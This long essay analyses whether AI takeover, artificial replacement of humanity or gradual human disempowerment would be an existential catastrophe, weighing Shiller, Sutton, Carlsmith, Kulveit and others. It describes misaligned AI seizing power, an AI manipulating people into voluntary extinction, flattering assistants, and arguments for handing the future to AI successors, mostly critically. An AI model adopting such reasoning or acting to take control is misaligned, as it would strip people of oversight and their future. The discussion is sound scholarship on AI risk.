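Uploading means transferring a mind to a computer that reproduces the computations of the original brain. It is a hard case because whether it kills people depends on what a person is. If a person is a pattern of memories, values and thoughts, uploading everyone might kill nobody. But if a person is a living animal, a procedure that destroys the brain kills that person and creates someone else with the same memories, so using it on everyone would kill the whole human population. Science could establish that the upload behaves exactly like the original without settling which view is right.

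Successors with alien values might enjoy their lives greatly without caring about friendship, art, fairness or anything else humans recognise. Under Greaves's definition, this would not be extinction, because intelligent, sentient life would continue. Whether it would be an existential catastrophe depends on how much such lives are worth, which is also the main question about AI systems that take power against human wishes.

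The peaceful handover and the massacre count the same way under three of the table's four definitions, although most people would think the difference between them enormous. The philosopher David Benatar distinguishes a *killing-extinction* from a *dying-extinction*, roughly an involuntary end from a voluntary one. Torres describes a case near the boundary, in which a superintelligence persuades everyone that having children is wrong and the species dies out over about 120 years. Torres sees nothing bad in this result if the arguments were good and people chose freely. But Torres gives this AI a superhuman power of social manipulation, and an outsider would find it very hard to tell whether it had persuaded people or manipulated them.

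It is clearest to use "human extinction" only for the death of all biological humans, and to state separately how they died and what, if anything, replaced them. By this usage, Case 3 is a human extinction. Whether it is also an existential catastrophe depends on the value of what follows, and by the broad definitions it is not one.

### The case for replacement

Some people go further and argue that a handover would be good. Samuel, in *Inside the movement of AI successionists*, describes a fringe but growing movement that wants humanity to build an AI worthy of succeeding it. The most careful version of the argument is older than the movement's current prominence. The philosopher Derek Shiller, in *In Defense of Artificial Replacement*, published in the journal *Bioethics* in 2017, argues roughly as follows:

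1. People will be able to build artificial minds that match natural ones in every morally relevant way, including consciousness.
2. The builders will be able to leave out flaws that evolution gave humans, such as ageing, cruelty and desires nobody can satisfy.
3. We should greatly improve the well-being of future generations when the cost to us is comparatively low, even if this changes who will exist.
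4. Resources are finite, and the land, energy and materials that support human lives could support better artificial ones.
5. So, once such beings are possible, humanity should bring about its own extinction and leave the resources to them.

Shiller assumes the first two steps and defends the third. Most people agree that it is wrong to enrich ourselves by wrecking the climate for later generations. But our choices about energy also affect who meets whom and therefore who is born. The people living in the hotter world would not otherwise have existed, so we have not made any of them worse off. If the choice is still wrong, it must be because it produces a worse-off population in place of a better-off one. Shiller thinks the same reasoning gives us a reason to choose the better-off population when it is artificial.

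Shiller's proposal excludes force and suicide. Humans would have fewer children or none, and the last generation would have its artificial progeny to keep it company. Shiller does not say that anyone should lose the right to have children, and leaves open whether replacement is a duty or merely "the good and decent thing" to do. Shiller even allows for keeping small human communities for the sake of diversity. In that case the species would survive, and the proposal would no longer involve human extinction in the plain sense.

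Shiller also answers several objections. If struggle and imperfection make lives better, designers could include the right amount, which is unlikely to be exactly the amount humans have. Improving humans instead would mean working with bodies that were never designed for easy repair and would still need a great deal of food and space. Replacing humans need not reduce diversity, because artificial beings could vary far more than humans do.

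In a 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, Richard Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning, argued that humanity will inevitably be succeeded by AI systems or by humans augmented by AI. He reasoned that humanity has no unified government or shared view that could control what happens, that researchers will eventually work out how intelligence works, that they will not stop at the human level, and that over time the most intelligent beings will gain resources and power.

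This argument is mostly a prediction, and it would hold just as well if the successors were horrible. Each step is also open to challenge. An international ban would undermine the first and third, and the fourth assumes that intelligence brings power by itself. Sutton separately thinks the transition could be good, with intelligence that people understand and design replacing intelligence that merely reproduces itself. That judgement needs its own argument about what makes the successors valuable.

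Daniel Faggella tries to supply a standard with the idea of a "worthy successor", an intelligence so capable and morally valuable that people would gladly let it determine the future of life. Researchers discuss how humanity should define and create one in the podcast series that includes *Benjamin Bratton*. The argument for giving such a successor control needs three premises: that moral value does not depend on species, that some possible AI would have much more of it than humans do, and that the more valuable being should be in charge. The third does not follow from the other two, because a being can have more moral value than others without having a right to control what is theirs.

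### Consent, attachment and doubt

Shiller's ban on force makes the proposal much more defensible, but may also make it unworkable. The human population would shrink if average fertility stayed low enough, but any community whose fertility stayed above replacement would keep growing. Some religious communities would surely refuse to die out, so someone would have to pressure them to complete the replacement, perhaps by diverting the land and energy they needed. The consent of most people does not cover those who refuse, and one generation cannot consent for the next, though Sutton's argument does not rely on consent.

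A second reply appeals to special concern for human beings. Finneron-Burns, borrowing a distinction from the philosopher Bernard Williams, argues that whether humans or machines write the symphonies can matter to us even if it does not matter from the point of view of the universe. Shiller regards this attachment as a bias like favouritism towards one's own race or sex. That comparison overlooks the fact that people also favour their own children without thinking other children worth less, and it would be odd to call parents bigots for refusing to swap their daughter for a happier child.

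Attachment to humanity also affects whether step 3 applies, since that step holds only when we would lose comparatively little. If people care deeply about humanity continuing, giving that up is a large loss even when nobody suffers physically. Shiller could reply that the gains to countless future beings would outweigh this loss, but then the argument requires a considerable sacrifice, which is harder to justify than a small kindness.

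Shiller cites Lenman's *On becoming extinct* (2002) for the claim that an earlier end to humanity is not inherently bad. Lenman does argue that the timing of extinction doesn't matter from an impersonal perspective, but he also defends concern for the species as reasonable on local and personal grounds, since people want successors who will think about them and their work. Artificial beings might partly satisfy that wish. In *Why we should create artificial offspring*, John Danaher argues that creating them could make human lives more meaningful, partly because human-like lives would continue after ours. His argument supports creating artificial descendants but doesn't give humans a reason to disappear.

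The most serious practical objection to replacing humanity is doubt about whether its artificial successors would be conscious. Shiller calls it "very reasonable" to think we could never know whether we had created artificial minds, but adds that this does not affect the moral question. That is true, and anyone who rejects replacement only because of this doubt should be ready to reconsider if it is resolved. Until then, the doubt matters a great deal. Suppose a human future is worth 100, and a future of artificial successors is worth 150 if they are conscious and 0 if they are not. Replacement has the higher expected value only if the probability that they are conscious is above two-thirds. If a future of conscious successors is worth 1,000 instead, a probability just over 10% is enough.

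People who expect vastly better successors could accept a great deal of doubt about whether those successors would be conscious if the only choice were between replacement now and no replacement ever. But humanity could also wait. A century of further research would take up little of a future that might last millions of years, whereas nobody could undo a handover to machines that turned out to feel nothing. Shiller's argument that machines could be conscious relies on copying what neurons do, which may be persuasive for a faithful upload of a human brain. It is much weaker for a system that learned to talk about feelings by imitating human writing, because such a system could describe joy or grief fluently whether or not it felt anything.

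## Permanent disempowerment of humans who survive

People are *disempowered* when they can no longer shape the decisions that determine their future. Sienicki and Sienicki call this permanent only if people have also lost every realistic way to regain that influence.

Takeover and disempowerment often go together, but either can happen without the other. In test case 4, a small group uses obedient AI to rule the world, so almost everybody is disempowered although no AI has taken over. An AI takeover could also stop short of full disempowerment. Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, imagines a misaligned system that has made too many copies of itself for humans to destroy, so the two sides agree to share power. Carlsmith doubts that such an agreement would last, because a system with long-term goals would still have reasons and opportunities to gain more power.

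Delegation differs from disempowerment because whoever delegates a decision can take it back. A company that lets AI choose its suppliers has given up little if its managers would notice a bad choice and could overrule it. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of how people use chatbots, also holds that deferring to an AI system is not in itself a sign of disempowerment. The line is harder to draw when people knowingly give power away permanently, as in test case 3, because they lose their influence by using it to choose that outcome. Carlsmith worries only about unintentional disempowerment and thinks that sharing power with AI may be right if people fully understand what they are choosing.

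Most individuals already have little power. One voter among a hundred million almost never decides an election, and a farmer under a dictatorship has even less say. But other people hold the power they lack, and large groups can sometimes win it back by striking or rebelling. If humanity were permanently disempowered, no group of people could win power back. A person with no say today might not notice the difference, which is one reason people disagree about how bad it would be.

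### Carlsmith, Dung and Nesov

Carlsmith divides the case for existential catastrophe from power-seeking AI by 2070 into six premises, and gives each a probability on the assumption that the earlier ones are true:

1. It becomes possible and affordable to build highly capable AI that makes plans and understands how power works (65%).
2. There are strong incentives to build it (80%).
3. Systems that would not seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than systems that would but still look attractive to use (40%).
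4. Some of the systems in use seek power in ways that do more than $1 trillion of damage (65%).
5. This grows until it permanently disempowers nearly all of humanity (40%).
6. That disempowerment is an existential catastrophe (95%).

The probabilities for the first five premises multiply to 5.4%, and including the sixth lowers the result to 5.1%. Carlsmith raised the overall estimate to more than 10% in 2022. Premise 5 is a forecast, while premise 6 is largely a value judgement. Someone who accepts the first five probabilities but gives premise 6 only 50% gets 2.7%, without disagreeing with Carlsmith about anything that will happen up to and including humanity's loss of power.

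Carlsmith admits he has not thought much about premise 6. It could be false if the AI systems that took over were conscious and happy, or partly shared human values, or if all very intelligent systems came to have the same good goals. Carlsmith finds the last idea unconvincing when it rests on some goals being objectively right, because a system programmed to lose at chess would not start trying to win just because it became more intelligent.

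The philosopher Leonard Dung, in *The argument for near term human disempowerment through AI* (2024), counts as disempowerment any condition in which humanity is permanently unable to determine its own future. Surviving humans would stand to AI as chimpanzees now stand to humans, who decide where chimpanzees can live and make plans without regard to what chimpanzees want. Dung also counts extinction as disempowerment, and considers it the most likely kind. After a critic called the term ambiguous, Dung agreed that it could have been clearer and said that it mainly meant perpetual oppression or extinction. This makes test case 2, in which a misaligned AI rules and humans live well on Earth, hard to classify. The case fits the comparison with chimpanzees, some of which live comfortably in sanctuaries, but people who live well don't seem oppressed in the usual sense.

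Vladimir Nesov's *Levels of Doom* distinguishes extinction from disempowerment and adds a third outcome, *eutopia*, a future that is good for humanity. Eutopia differs from disempowerment in the resources and freedom that people end up with. In a eutopia, anyone who wishes can grow into something far more capable than a human, under their own direction and with "no hard ceiling on relevance in the long run". People who prefer to remain biological humans also keep reasonable resources. If the AI lets people grow only into ornamental roles, or lets them die of old age against their will, they are disempowered. Nesov's definition of eutopia rules out a permanent cap but doesn't specify how small humanity's starting share of the universe's resources may be. Case 2 doesn't qualify as eutopia because people can never have any influence beyond Earth.

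Nesov also argues that confusing these outcomes spoils debates about risk. Many arguments that AI will kill everyone still suggest that it will disempower them if it cares about people just enough to keep them alive. Showing that an AI would probably spare humanity therefore does not answer someone who considers disempowerment nearly as bad as extinction.

### Gradual disempowerment

Carlsmith and Dung write about AI systems that try to gain power. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue that humanity could lose its influence even if no AI system tried to take it. CBS News covered this scenario in October 2026 in *The AI doom scenario you've never heard of*, which quotes a researcher who calls it "a civilization-scale problem".

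"Gradual Disempowerment" argues that economies, cultures and states serve people, however imperfectly, for two reasons. People steer them deliberately, for instance by voting and by choosing what to buy. These systems also need human work and thought to run, which limits how badly they can treat people. The second protection is easy to overlook because it has always been there, and AI could remove it.

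Most people have money to spend because they can do useful work. Consumer spending makes up about 70% of US GDP, and labour's share of GDP has stayed around 60% for over a century, so businesses mostly have to make things that workers want. If AI becomes better and cheaper at nearly every cognitive task, competition will push firms to replace people, and firms that insist on close human oversight will be at a disadvantage. People will also have less reason to train for jobs they expect to disappear, which will make human labour even less competitive. Wages may rise at first. In a simplified model that Kulveit and colleagues present, wages grow early in automation and collapse before it is complete, so a few years of rising pay would not rule out a later collapse.

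Culture has also depended on people, because until now ideas and customs could spread only through human minds. An ideology that ruined its followers tended to die out with them. AI systems can create and spread ideas themselves, so a harmful ideology could outlast the people it harms. AI systems can also try out new versions of an ideology faster than a society can learn to resist them. Kulveit and colleagues give an early and mostly harmless example in "Sydney", a volatile personality that emerged in Microsoft's Bing chatbot in 2023. Users' posts and news stories about Sydney entered the training data of later models, and a few lines of prompting can now produce similar behaviour in other companies' systems.

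States need people as taxpayers, officials and soldiers, and even a dictator needs security forces willing to obey. *Rentier states*, which live on income such as oil revenue, depend less on their citizens and tend to be less responsive to them. A government that lived on taxes from AI companies and kept order with machines would have even less to lose by ignoring the public. It might still hold elections, but they would have little effect on what it did.

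If one of these systems is used to correct another, it may gain more power over people. If wages disappear, the state could tax AI profits and pay everyone an income, but Kulveit and colleagues argue that citizens would then depend on a state that no longer needed them. Similarly, a state that protected people from manipulative AI content would gain control over what they read. Influence in one system can also cause harm in another, as when tobacco companies used their wealth to shape government policy and public attitudes to smoking. Companies that profit from replacing people would have a strong motive to do the same.

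The result could be *relative disempowerment*, in which people grow richer while their share of power shrinks towards nothing, or *absolute disempowerment*, in which they struggle to meet basic needs. David Duvenaud, one of the paper's co-authors, told the interviewer Rob Wiblin in 2025 how the first might turn into the second. A family lives in luxury on an acre of land, perhaps for a long time, until the machine economy grows so large that land or energy becomes scarce. Others then come to see the family as "criminally decadent" for using an acre to support a few human brains when the same resources could run millions of digital minds.

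Kulveit and colleagues do not expect obedient AI to prevent disempowerment. Even if every system did exactly what its owner asked, each owner could give up a little more control to keep pace with competitors. Giving everyone a loyal AI representative might help people cooperate, but one of Kulveit's co-authors, in a comment on *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*, was unsure that it would be enough. Communities in an arms race could all have brilliant AI diplomats and still fail to reach a deal. The diplomats might compete to be the first to commit to positions they could not abandon, and the weaker communities might fear that any compromise would disempower them later.

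### Criticisms and replies

In *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, Tom Davidson accepts that human labour may lose its value but doubts that all humans would lose power. If people own the AI systems, the profits go to people. If AI systems earned wages, governments could tax them heavily. People with money would also decide which films, ideas and companions succeeded, and so keep some control over culture. The few dozen people who run the leading states and AI companies could ask truthful AI advisers where events were heading, and would have strong reason to cooperate before they lost power. Davidson guesses that a world where alignment is solved and everyone still loses power is a tenth as likely as extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI.

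Legal ownership may protect people less than Davidson expects. Duvenaud points out that the English aristocracy owned the land and had political connections before the Industrial Revolution, yet mostly missed out on the new wealth. Kings who once held absolute power became figureheads. These examples support only part of the argument. England's kings did not lose their power quietly, since their opponents executed Charles I and drove out James II. Both kings and aristocrats also lost out to other people, which is closer to Davidson's prediction than to the disempowerment of everyone.

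*Gradual Disempowerment, Shell Games and Flinches* describes a common mistake in replies to the theory. Specialists in one area assume that another will fix the problem, for example that the state will rescue the economy or that culture will restrain the state. But the economy, the state and culture are all becoming less dependent on people at the same time. This is a good answer to anyone who relies on taxes and elections to protect the general public, but it does not explain how the people at the top would lose control of AI systems that obey them.

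Davidson offers a version of the theory that might explain it. In this version, about 20 leading AI companies in several rival blocs sell systems that are somewhat misaligned but do not seek power. Customers like assistants that flatter them, and these customers adopt beliefs that justify handing more control to AI. People who want the truth use AI more cautiously and fall behind. This version is more plausible, but it requires AI to stay somewhat misaligned for years while millions of AI systems work on alignment. Davidson suspects that those systems would either make real progress or be misaligned enough to sabotage the work, which would bring back the more familiar danger of AI that seeks power.

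In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) objects that people in these scenarios barely react to what is happening to them. Kulveit and colleagues describe feedback that speeds up disempowerment but leave out feedback that could slow it, such as organised resistance or a sharp change in public attitudes. Jedlička expects that the prospect of extremely powerful AI could cause social upheaval before the technology arrives. This is a good reason to distrust any forecast of a smooth decline, but it does not show that people would win the resulting conflict. Timing would matter a great deal, because a general strike is a serious threat only while the economy still needs workers.

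*Preconditions of Gradual Disempowerment* makes the problem look worse by suggesting that Kulveit and colleagues overestimate how well today's institutions serve people. They acknowledge that these institutions do not fully satisfy people's wishes, but their argument still relies on feedback working well enough for societies to correct mistakes. If public understanding has already deteriorated, people may fail to recognise the danger or organise against it. That would also undermine Davidson's hope that people will have time to study a slow problem and respond as it develops.

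The theory is therefore more convincing as a warning that most people could lose power to a few than as a prediction that everyone will lose it. If a few people keep control, the outcome is much closer to test case 4 than to test case 2.

### Is case 2 a catastrophe?

In case 2, people live well on Earth but have no say in anything beyond it. The argument that this is a catastrophe depends mainly on how much they have lost. Earth receives roughly one part in two billion of the Sun's light, and the Milky Way alone contains at least 100 billion stars. If the value of humanity's future rises in proportion to the resources people can use, confining them to Earth destroys almost all of that value, however pleasant their lives are. Kulveit and colleagues similarly consider relative disempowerment an enormous loss of human potential, even if living standards never fall.

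People in case 2 would also depend on the AI's goodwill, because they could not enforce any promise it made. Suppose there is a 0.1% chance each year that the AI stops protecting them. The chance that its protection lasts 1,000 years is

0.999^1000 ≈ 37%,

and the chance that it lasts 10,000 years is less than 0.01%. This calculation assumes that the annual risk never falls, which may be too pessimistic, since an AI that had protected people for a thousand years would probably be a reliable one. Human governments also endanger their citizens, for example by keeping nuclear weapons. But people can sometimes replace a dangerous government, and in case 2 they could never replace the AI.

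The people in case 2, however, might reasonably doubt that anything has gone wrong. They are healthy and comfortable, and few of them would have had any say over distant galaxies under human rule either. Nesov notes that many people today feel both disempowered and "OK". If the people in case 2 also govern Earth, with courts and elections that really decide how they live, they have more control over their daily lives than much of humanity has now.

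The size of the loss is also disputable. Someone may care more about how well people live than about how many there are, or think that each additional galaxy adds less value than the last. On either view, case 2 might not destroy enough of the future's expected value to meet Greaves's threshold for an existential catastrophe, even without counting any value the AI creates elsewhere.

Human rule may also have no value in itself. Carlsmith does not claim that people have a deep right to power over AI systems, and Davidson argues that refusing to hand decisions to aligned AI could be a grave mistake, since humans are often selfish and incompetent. Davidson's argument gives little reassurance about case 2, where the AI is misaligned. Wiblin raised a harder objection with Duvenaud, that if some things are good whatever people think of them, a future humans do not control might still be good. Duvenaud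 replied that people who keep control can choose such a future if they come to want it, but that getting it after losing control by accident would be a strange coincidence.

Duvenaud's reply is persuasive, and it does not depend on human rule being valuable in itself, only on control being a way to avoid irreversible mistakes. This is a strong reason to prevent case 2, but it does not establish how bad case 2 would be. The human side of the outcome is an existential catastrophe if value keeps growing with scale, but a serious and risky loss that falls short of one if most of what matters can exist on one planet. Either way, it need not be a catastrophe for the people living through it.

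### Could anyone know that it was permanent?

The AI in case 2 might one day decide to hand power back, but people who can only hope for this have no means of recovery. If the AI did hand power back, the disempowerment would turn out to have been temporary, like a dictatorship that looks permanent and then falls.

Subramanyam Sahoo's *Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (2026) describes how a gradual handover of decisions to AI might become irreversible. People lose the skills they no longer practise, until they cannot challenge AI's decisions. The claim that they could never regain this ability needs more support, because people can relearn lost skills if they have records and enough time. Permanent loss would require something more, such as an AI that actively prevented recovery or a food supply that would fail if anyone switched the machines off.

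Kulveit and colleagues propose measuring human influence through indicators such as AI's share of GDP, the proportion of major corporate decisions that AI makes and the complexity of legislation. These indicators could show that influence was falling, but not that the loss was permanent. Kulveit and colleagues say researchers still need to identify the tipping points beyond which human influence is critically compromised. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) warns that the decline may be too subtle for people to notice before they have given up their authority, and calls for a formal framework that clearly defines gradual disempowerment.

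The British monarchy shows how hard it can be to identify when a loss of power becomes permanent. Queen Anne refused to approve a bill in 1708, and no monarch has refused one since. Nobody at the time could have known that this was the last royal veto, and it is still difficult to say when monarchs lost the power to veto bills. A sudden AI takeover would be easier to notice, but people still could not be sure that the AI would never break down or be defeated by a rival.

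It would also be dangerous for people to believe wrongly that they had lost power for ever, because they might stop trying to regain it. Jedlička uses the example of a bank run, in which customers make a similar mistake: they wrongly believe a bank is failing, withdraw their money and make it fail. A government could guard against a false belief that it had lost power by regularly overruling its AI systems on decisions that matter and checking that its orders take effect. If they did, it would know it still had some power. Otherwise it would know it had lost control, but not whether the loss was permanent.

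## How much a future run by misaligned AI would be worth

In test case 2, people keep Earth and a misaligned AI has nearly everything else. The value of that future, judged impartially, depends on what the AI does with the rest. It might fill the galaxy with machinery that nobody could care about, or with happy minds.

On the expected-value definition, whether an AI takeover is an existential catastrophe depends on how much of the value at stake would remain in a future run by AI. A takeover would fall short of Greaves's 50% loss threshold if more than half of that value remained, and short of the 90% threshold if more than a tenth did. MacAskill (2026), in *Supplement: The Basic Case for Better Futures*, sets a much stricter standard, calling an outcome "near-0" only if it lies within 0.1 percentage points of zero on a scale where a best feasible future is 100%. MacAskill adds that, from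 many perspectives, a misaligned takeover is very unlikely to be worth literally nothing.

### The fragility of value

In *Value is Fragile* (2009), Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the first people to warn about misaligned AI, gave the best-known argument that a future not shaped by detailed inheritance from human morals would contain "almost nothing of worth".

Strangeness is not the worry. Yudkowsky expects beings with unrecognisable pleasures and incomprehensible projects if things go *well*. The fear is of a dull universe, and three imagined minds illustrate how one could come about. One has every human value except a dislike of repetition, so it replays its single best experience until the end of time. Another wants the feelings people enjoy but doesn't care whether they match anything real, so it feels that it has found love or helped a friend when it has done neither. The last makes real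 discoveries but has no consciousness, so nobody enjoys them. (Yudkowsky was unsure whether such a mind is possible.)

The argument has roughly five premises:

1. Human values have many parts, and no short formula captures them.
2. Losing just one of certain parts would destroy nearly all the value of the future.
3. Other minds will not arrive at these values simply by becoming more intelligent.
4. A powerful AI will reshape the world very thoroughly to suit its own goals.
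5. Little of value appears unless some agent is trying to produce it.

The first is the easiest to accept. In *Complexity of value*, Yudkowsky says that an AI would need a large amount of information to do the right thing without observing humans any further. But developers now train AI on vast amounts of human writing, so a modern system probably has much of that information. That doesn't settle whether its goals reflect what it has learned.

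The three minds illustrate the second premise, but each completely lacks some part of human value. An AI that disliked repetition slightly less than we do might only produce a future somewhat more repetitive than we would like. *On the fragility of values* argues that if an AI's goals include human values in full, alongside some unrelated goal, the world it runs could still be good. On this view, values are fairly robust once someone has spelled them out, and the danger is leaving something out of the definition.

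Yudkowsky defends the third premise well. He argues that the human appetite for novelty is a product of evolution, and that a different kind of agent might explore only while exploring helped it achieve its goals, then repeat the best option it had found. By the agent's own standards this would not be a mistake, contrary to the common objection that a superintelligence would surely see endless repetition as pointless.

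Carlsmith examines the fourth premise closely. Similar goals tend to recommend similar actions until someone pushes one to an extreme. People who want the highest average happiness and people who want the greatest total happiness can both support curing a painful disease. Given a galaxy, the first group might create a few ecstatic beings and the second a vast number of moderately happy ones. Carlsmith questions whether every sophisticated mind would optimise this hard. An AI might get 99% of what it wants from a small amount of resources, or care partly about how it acts as well as the results. A slightly wrong idea of honesty also seems much less dangerous than a desire for paperclips.

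A reader of *On the fragility of values* disputes the fifth premise by noting that the modern world produces huge quantities of carbon dioxide although nobody is trying to maximise it. An AI economy might likewise produce happy minds as a by-product. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, expects such incidental value to be tiny compared with what agents could create on purpose. That is plausible, but the comparison matters only if some agent with a large share of the resources does try to create value.

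### Human differences

In essays on how people should treat minds unlike their own, Carlsmith points out that the theory of fragile value applies to humans too. People's values differ at least slightly. If any slight difference ruined a future, a future built on your neighbour's ideals would be nearly worthless to you, and you would have little reason to prefer human rule to rule by AI.

Defenders of the theory can answer that humans would come to agree if they thought for long enough. Greenblatt expects "substantial convergence" among thoughtful people, but less between people and AI systems, because current training may leave AI with messy and oddly specific values. The case for near-zero value then depends on a prediction about humans. Thousands of years of moral disagreement are a reason to doubt that prediction, although nobody has yet had the time or intelligence for the kind of reflection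 Greenblatt has in mind.

Carlsmith also asks whether the future would be worth more if many AI systems with different goals shared power. If they just divided up the universe, one might make paperclips, another staples and another thumb-tacks, which would be more varied but no better. Real rivals might interact in healthier ways, though Carlsmith has not found a convincing account of how. Some might value the autonomy of others, which would leave room for ways of life they did not share.

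### Christiano's good successors

Christiano considered the same problem in 2018 and was much less certain. He guessed that an unaligned AI flourishing on its own terms would recover about 25% of the expected value lost by building it, but said that with more thought his estimate could fall to 0% or rise above 90%. At 25%, a takeover would destroy three-quarters of the value at stake, which meets Greaves's lower threshold for an existential catastrophe but not the higher one.

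He calls an AI a *good successor* if he would rather give it control of the world than take a gamble with a 10% chance of extinction and a 90% chance of aligned AI. If a future with aligned AI is worth 100 and extinction is worth 0, a good successor's future has to be worth more than 90.

Christiano argues that some unaligned AI could meet this standard. He imagines simulating evolution until it produces a civilisation slightly less mature than ours, then showing its members the real world and letting them run it. If every civilisation did this, each would give up its own world and get another, which seems better for everyone than a 10% risk of extinction. Selfish civilisations would undermine this exchange by taking a new world without giving up their own. The simulators would therefore test whether the simulated people would make the same offer to others, and release only those who would.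 We might be in such a test ourselves, in which case we would be released if we made the offer.

Christiano admits that the plan is "completely insane" and hopelessly impractical. He uses it to show that at least some unaligned AI systems would be good successors, and infers that there are probably many more. The inference is weak because a civilisation that passes a test for kindness already shares an important human value, so the example is little evidence about minds that don't. The testers would also have to predict how aliens would behave once free, which might be about as hard as aligning an AI.

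We can also learn little from the example about the AI that companies are likely to build. Christiano thinks it could as easily resemble a corporation as a child, and pictures an automated PepsiCo spreading through the universe in pursuit of profit. He separates whether an AI's welfare matters from whether it wants good things. A conscious PepsiCo might deserve kind treatment, but that would not be a reason to give it a galaxy. Christiano also worries that developers will make AI systems very good at seeming sympathetic, so that anyone who objects to giving them power looks like a monster.

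### What AI might inherit from people

Matthew Barnett, in *Analyzing the moral value of unaligned AIs* (2024), thinks a misaligned AI would probably be less alien than this. He expects the many ideas in human data about what is worth having to influence AI systems' preferences, even if imperfectly. He concedes that an AI could understand human concepts without sharing human preferences.

In *Foom & Doom 2* (2025), Steven Byrnes accepts that the apparent niceness of a chatbot like Claude is some evidence about current systems, but he expects future AI to be different. He argues that training on human data is safer than reinforcement learning. If rewards increasingly determine what a system does, the human ideas it started with may influence its goals less.

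Greenblatt argues that any guess about the values of these AI systems should also take into account that they took power against human wishes. This creates a selection effect, because systems that had absorbed human morality well would presumably be less likely to seize power. The average chatbot may therefore be a poor guide to the values of the systems that do.

Nate Soares and Rob Bensinger are much more pessimistic than Barnett. *Superintelligent AI is necessary for an amazing future* (2022) ranks a future run by misaligned AI well below one run by a random alien species, which it ranks well below one run by humans who never build superintelligence. Evolution would have shaped the aliens as it shaped us, perhaps giving them a need to get along in groups, whereas developers select AI for being good at tasks. The comparison gives little weight to AI's advantage of having learned from human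 writing, which the aliens would never have seen.

### Conscious AI systems

An AI with a pointless goal could still have a good life. Barnett imagines a civilisation of conscious paperclip makers who enjoy their work, and sees no reason to rank their desire for a paperclip below a person's desire for a luxury watch. He thinks consciousness may arise naturally in sophisticated minds, since humans and octopuses are probably both conscious even though their last common ancestor was a primitive worm that lived more than 530 million years ago.

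Soares and Bensinger are about 90% confident that fewer than 1% of randomly produced superintelligences would be conscious. They consider human consciousness an accident of evolutionary history. They imagine a time machine that resets the universe until a particular outcome occurs, which gives it great power over the future without thinking. This shows that powerful behaviour does not prove consciousness, but a real AI has to find its plans by processing information, and nobody knows which kinds of processing are conscious. Octopuses don't settle whether AI would be conscious either, since they are also products of evolution.

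Conscious AI would also change the value of a future run by humans. *The stakes of AI moral status* points out that AI could soon account for most of civilisation's cognition, so if AI systems have interests that matter, much of what is morally important will happen to them. Bradley and Saad (2024), in *AI Alignment vs. AI Ethical Treatment*, argue that it would be extremely hard to avoid both building dangerous unaligned systems and mistreating systems that deserve moral consideration. If humans kept control and treated billions of conscious AI workers badly, their future would be worth much less than it appeared.

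Barnett doubts that humans would use the universe especially well themselves. Few people want to create happy beings for those beings' own sake, and he expects most wealth to be spent on consumption by people already alive. Greenblatt replies that people's views will change as they reflect and get better advice. Even if the people who wanted to do good on a huge scale held only 10% of wealth, they might buy most of the available computing power cheaply from others who preferred land on Earth or other status symbols.

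### Adding up the value

A misaligned AI might also leave something to humans. Greenblatt considers it reasonably likely that AI systems would give a little weight to the wishes of people already alive, but thinks most of the future's value would probably be lost anyway. Humans might not get even that, according to Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, if rival AI systems were locked in an industrial race where protecting people would take up a substantial share of any one system's resources, or if an AI made a mistake.

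A simple model combines these possibilities. Let s be a group's share of all resources, and let v be the value the whole future would have if every resource were used as that group uses its own. The value of the future is then

V = s₁ × v₁ + s₂ × v₂ + s₃ × v₃ + …

The table applies this to two invented futures, on a scale where a best feasible future is worth 100.

| Use of resources | Bleak share | Bleak v | Hopeful share | Hopeful v |
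|---|---|---|---|---|
| Surviving humans | 0.0001% | 60 | 1% | 60 |
| Conscious AI workers | 1% | 10 | 9% | 40 |
| The AI's own projects | 98.9999% | 1 | 90% | 50 |
| **Total value** | | **1.1** | | **49.2** |

Suppose people had confidently expected a human-run future worth 60, and that extinction is worth 0. The bleak takeover destroys about 98% of the value at stake, which makes it an existential catastrophe at either of Greaves's thresholds, while the hopeful one destroys 18% and meets neither threshold.

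Almost all the difference comes from the value of the AI's own projects. Raising the human share in the bleak future from one part in a million to 1% brings the total to only about 1.7. This assumes, as in case 2, that value rises in proportion to resources.

Someone unsure which future to expect can average their values, weighted by probability. Giving the hopeful future a 30% chance produces an expected value of about 15.5, or 26% of 60, which is close to Christiano's guess. For the expected loss to exceed 90%, the hopeful future must have a chance of no more than about 10%. The near-zero view therefore requires considerable confidence that AI would not produce much of value, as well as an explanation of how it might fail to.

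The value of the human-run future matters just as much. MacAskill uses 10% of a best feasible future as an illustrative expected value for a future that avoids catastrophe. If humans achieved only that 10%, even the bleak takeover, with the same AI, would destroy about 89% of the value at stake, just under Greaves's higher threshold.

### How moral views change the answer

Filling in the v columns requires a view about what is good, as well as facts about the AI. To a *hedonist*, who thinks that only pleasure and suffering matter in themselves, the mind that replays its best experience forever might be an excellent outcome, and a civilisation without consciousness would be worth nothing, whatever it discovered. Even a hedonist would not necessarily give conscious AI a high score. Greenblatt thinks that two agents who both want to create good experiences could differ a hundredfold in how much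 value they get from the same computing power.

Another view values a future by whether beings get what they want. Barnett notes that a being may then not need to be conscious for its preferences to count, and an AI that rules the universe would be very well placed to satisfy its own. But this view needs a way of counting preferences. A paperclip maximiser that controls a galaxy might be counted as having one very large preference or trillions of identical ones, and depending on the count, its future could be worth almost nothing or an enormous amount.

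People who especially value human culture will put a low value on most futures without it, including joyful ones. Barnett rejects the view that preserving the human species matters more than the interests of individuals, calling it speciesist. But people can hold the near-zero view without believing that the species matters more. Soares and Bensinger would welcome strange alien friends, and think people might even come to value a fascinating civilisation of crystals that had no feelings. They judge futures by values that come from human minds, but those values can include concern for beings who are nothing like us.

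### Displaced aliens

A future run by misaligned AI could also have negative value even if no AIs suffered. MacAskill measures the value of the future by how much difference Earth-originating life makes to the universe. An AI that spread worthless structures through space might occupy places where aliens would otherwise have built something good, which would leave the universe worse than if Earth had stayed lifeless.

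MacAskill thinks there is perhaps an even chance that aliens would settle our part of the universe if nobody from Earth did, and assumes for simplicity that civilisations that meet split the disputed resources evenly. On average, the AI would then take a quarter of the resources from aliens and use three-quarters overall. If the aliens' way of using resources has a v of 50 and the AI's is the bleak 1.1, the effect of the takeover is

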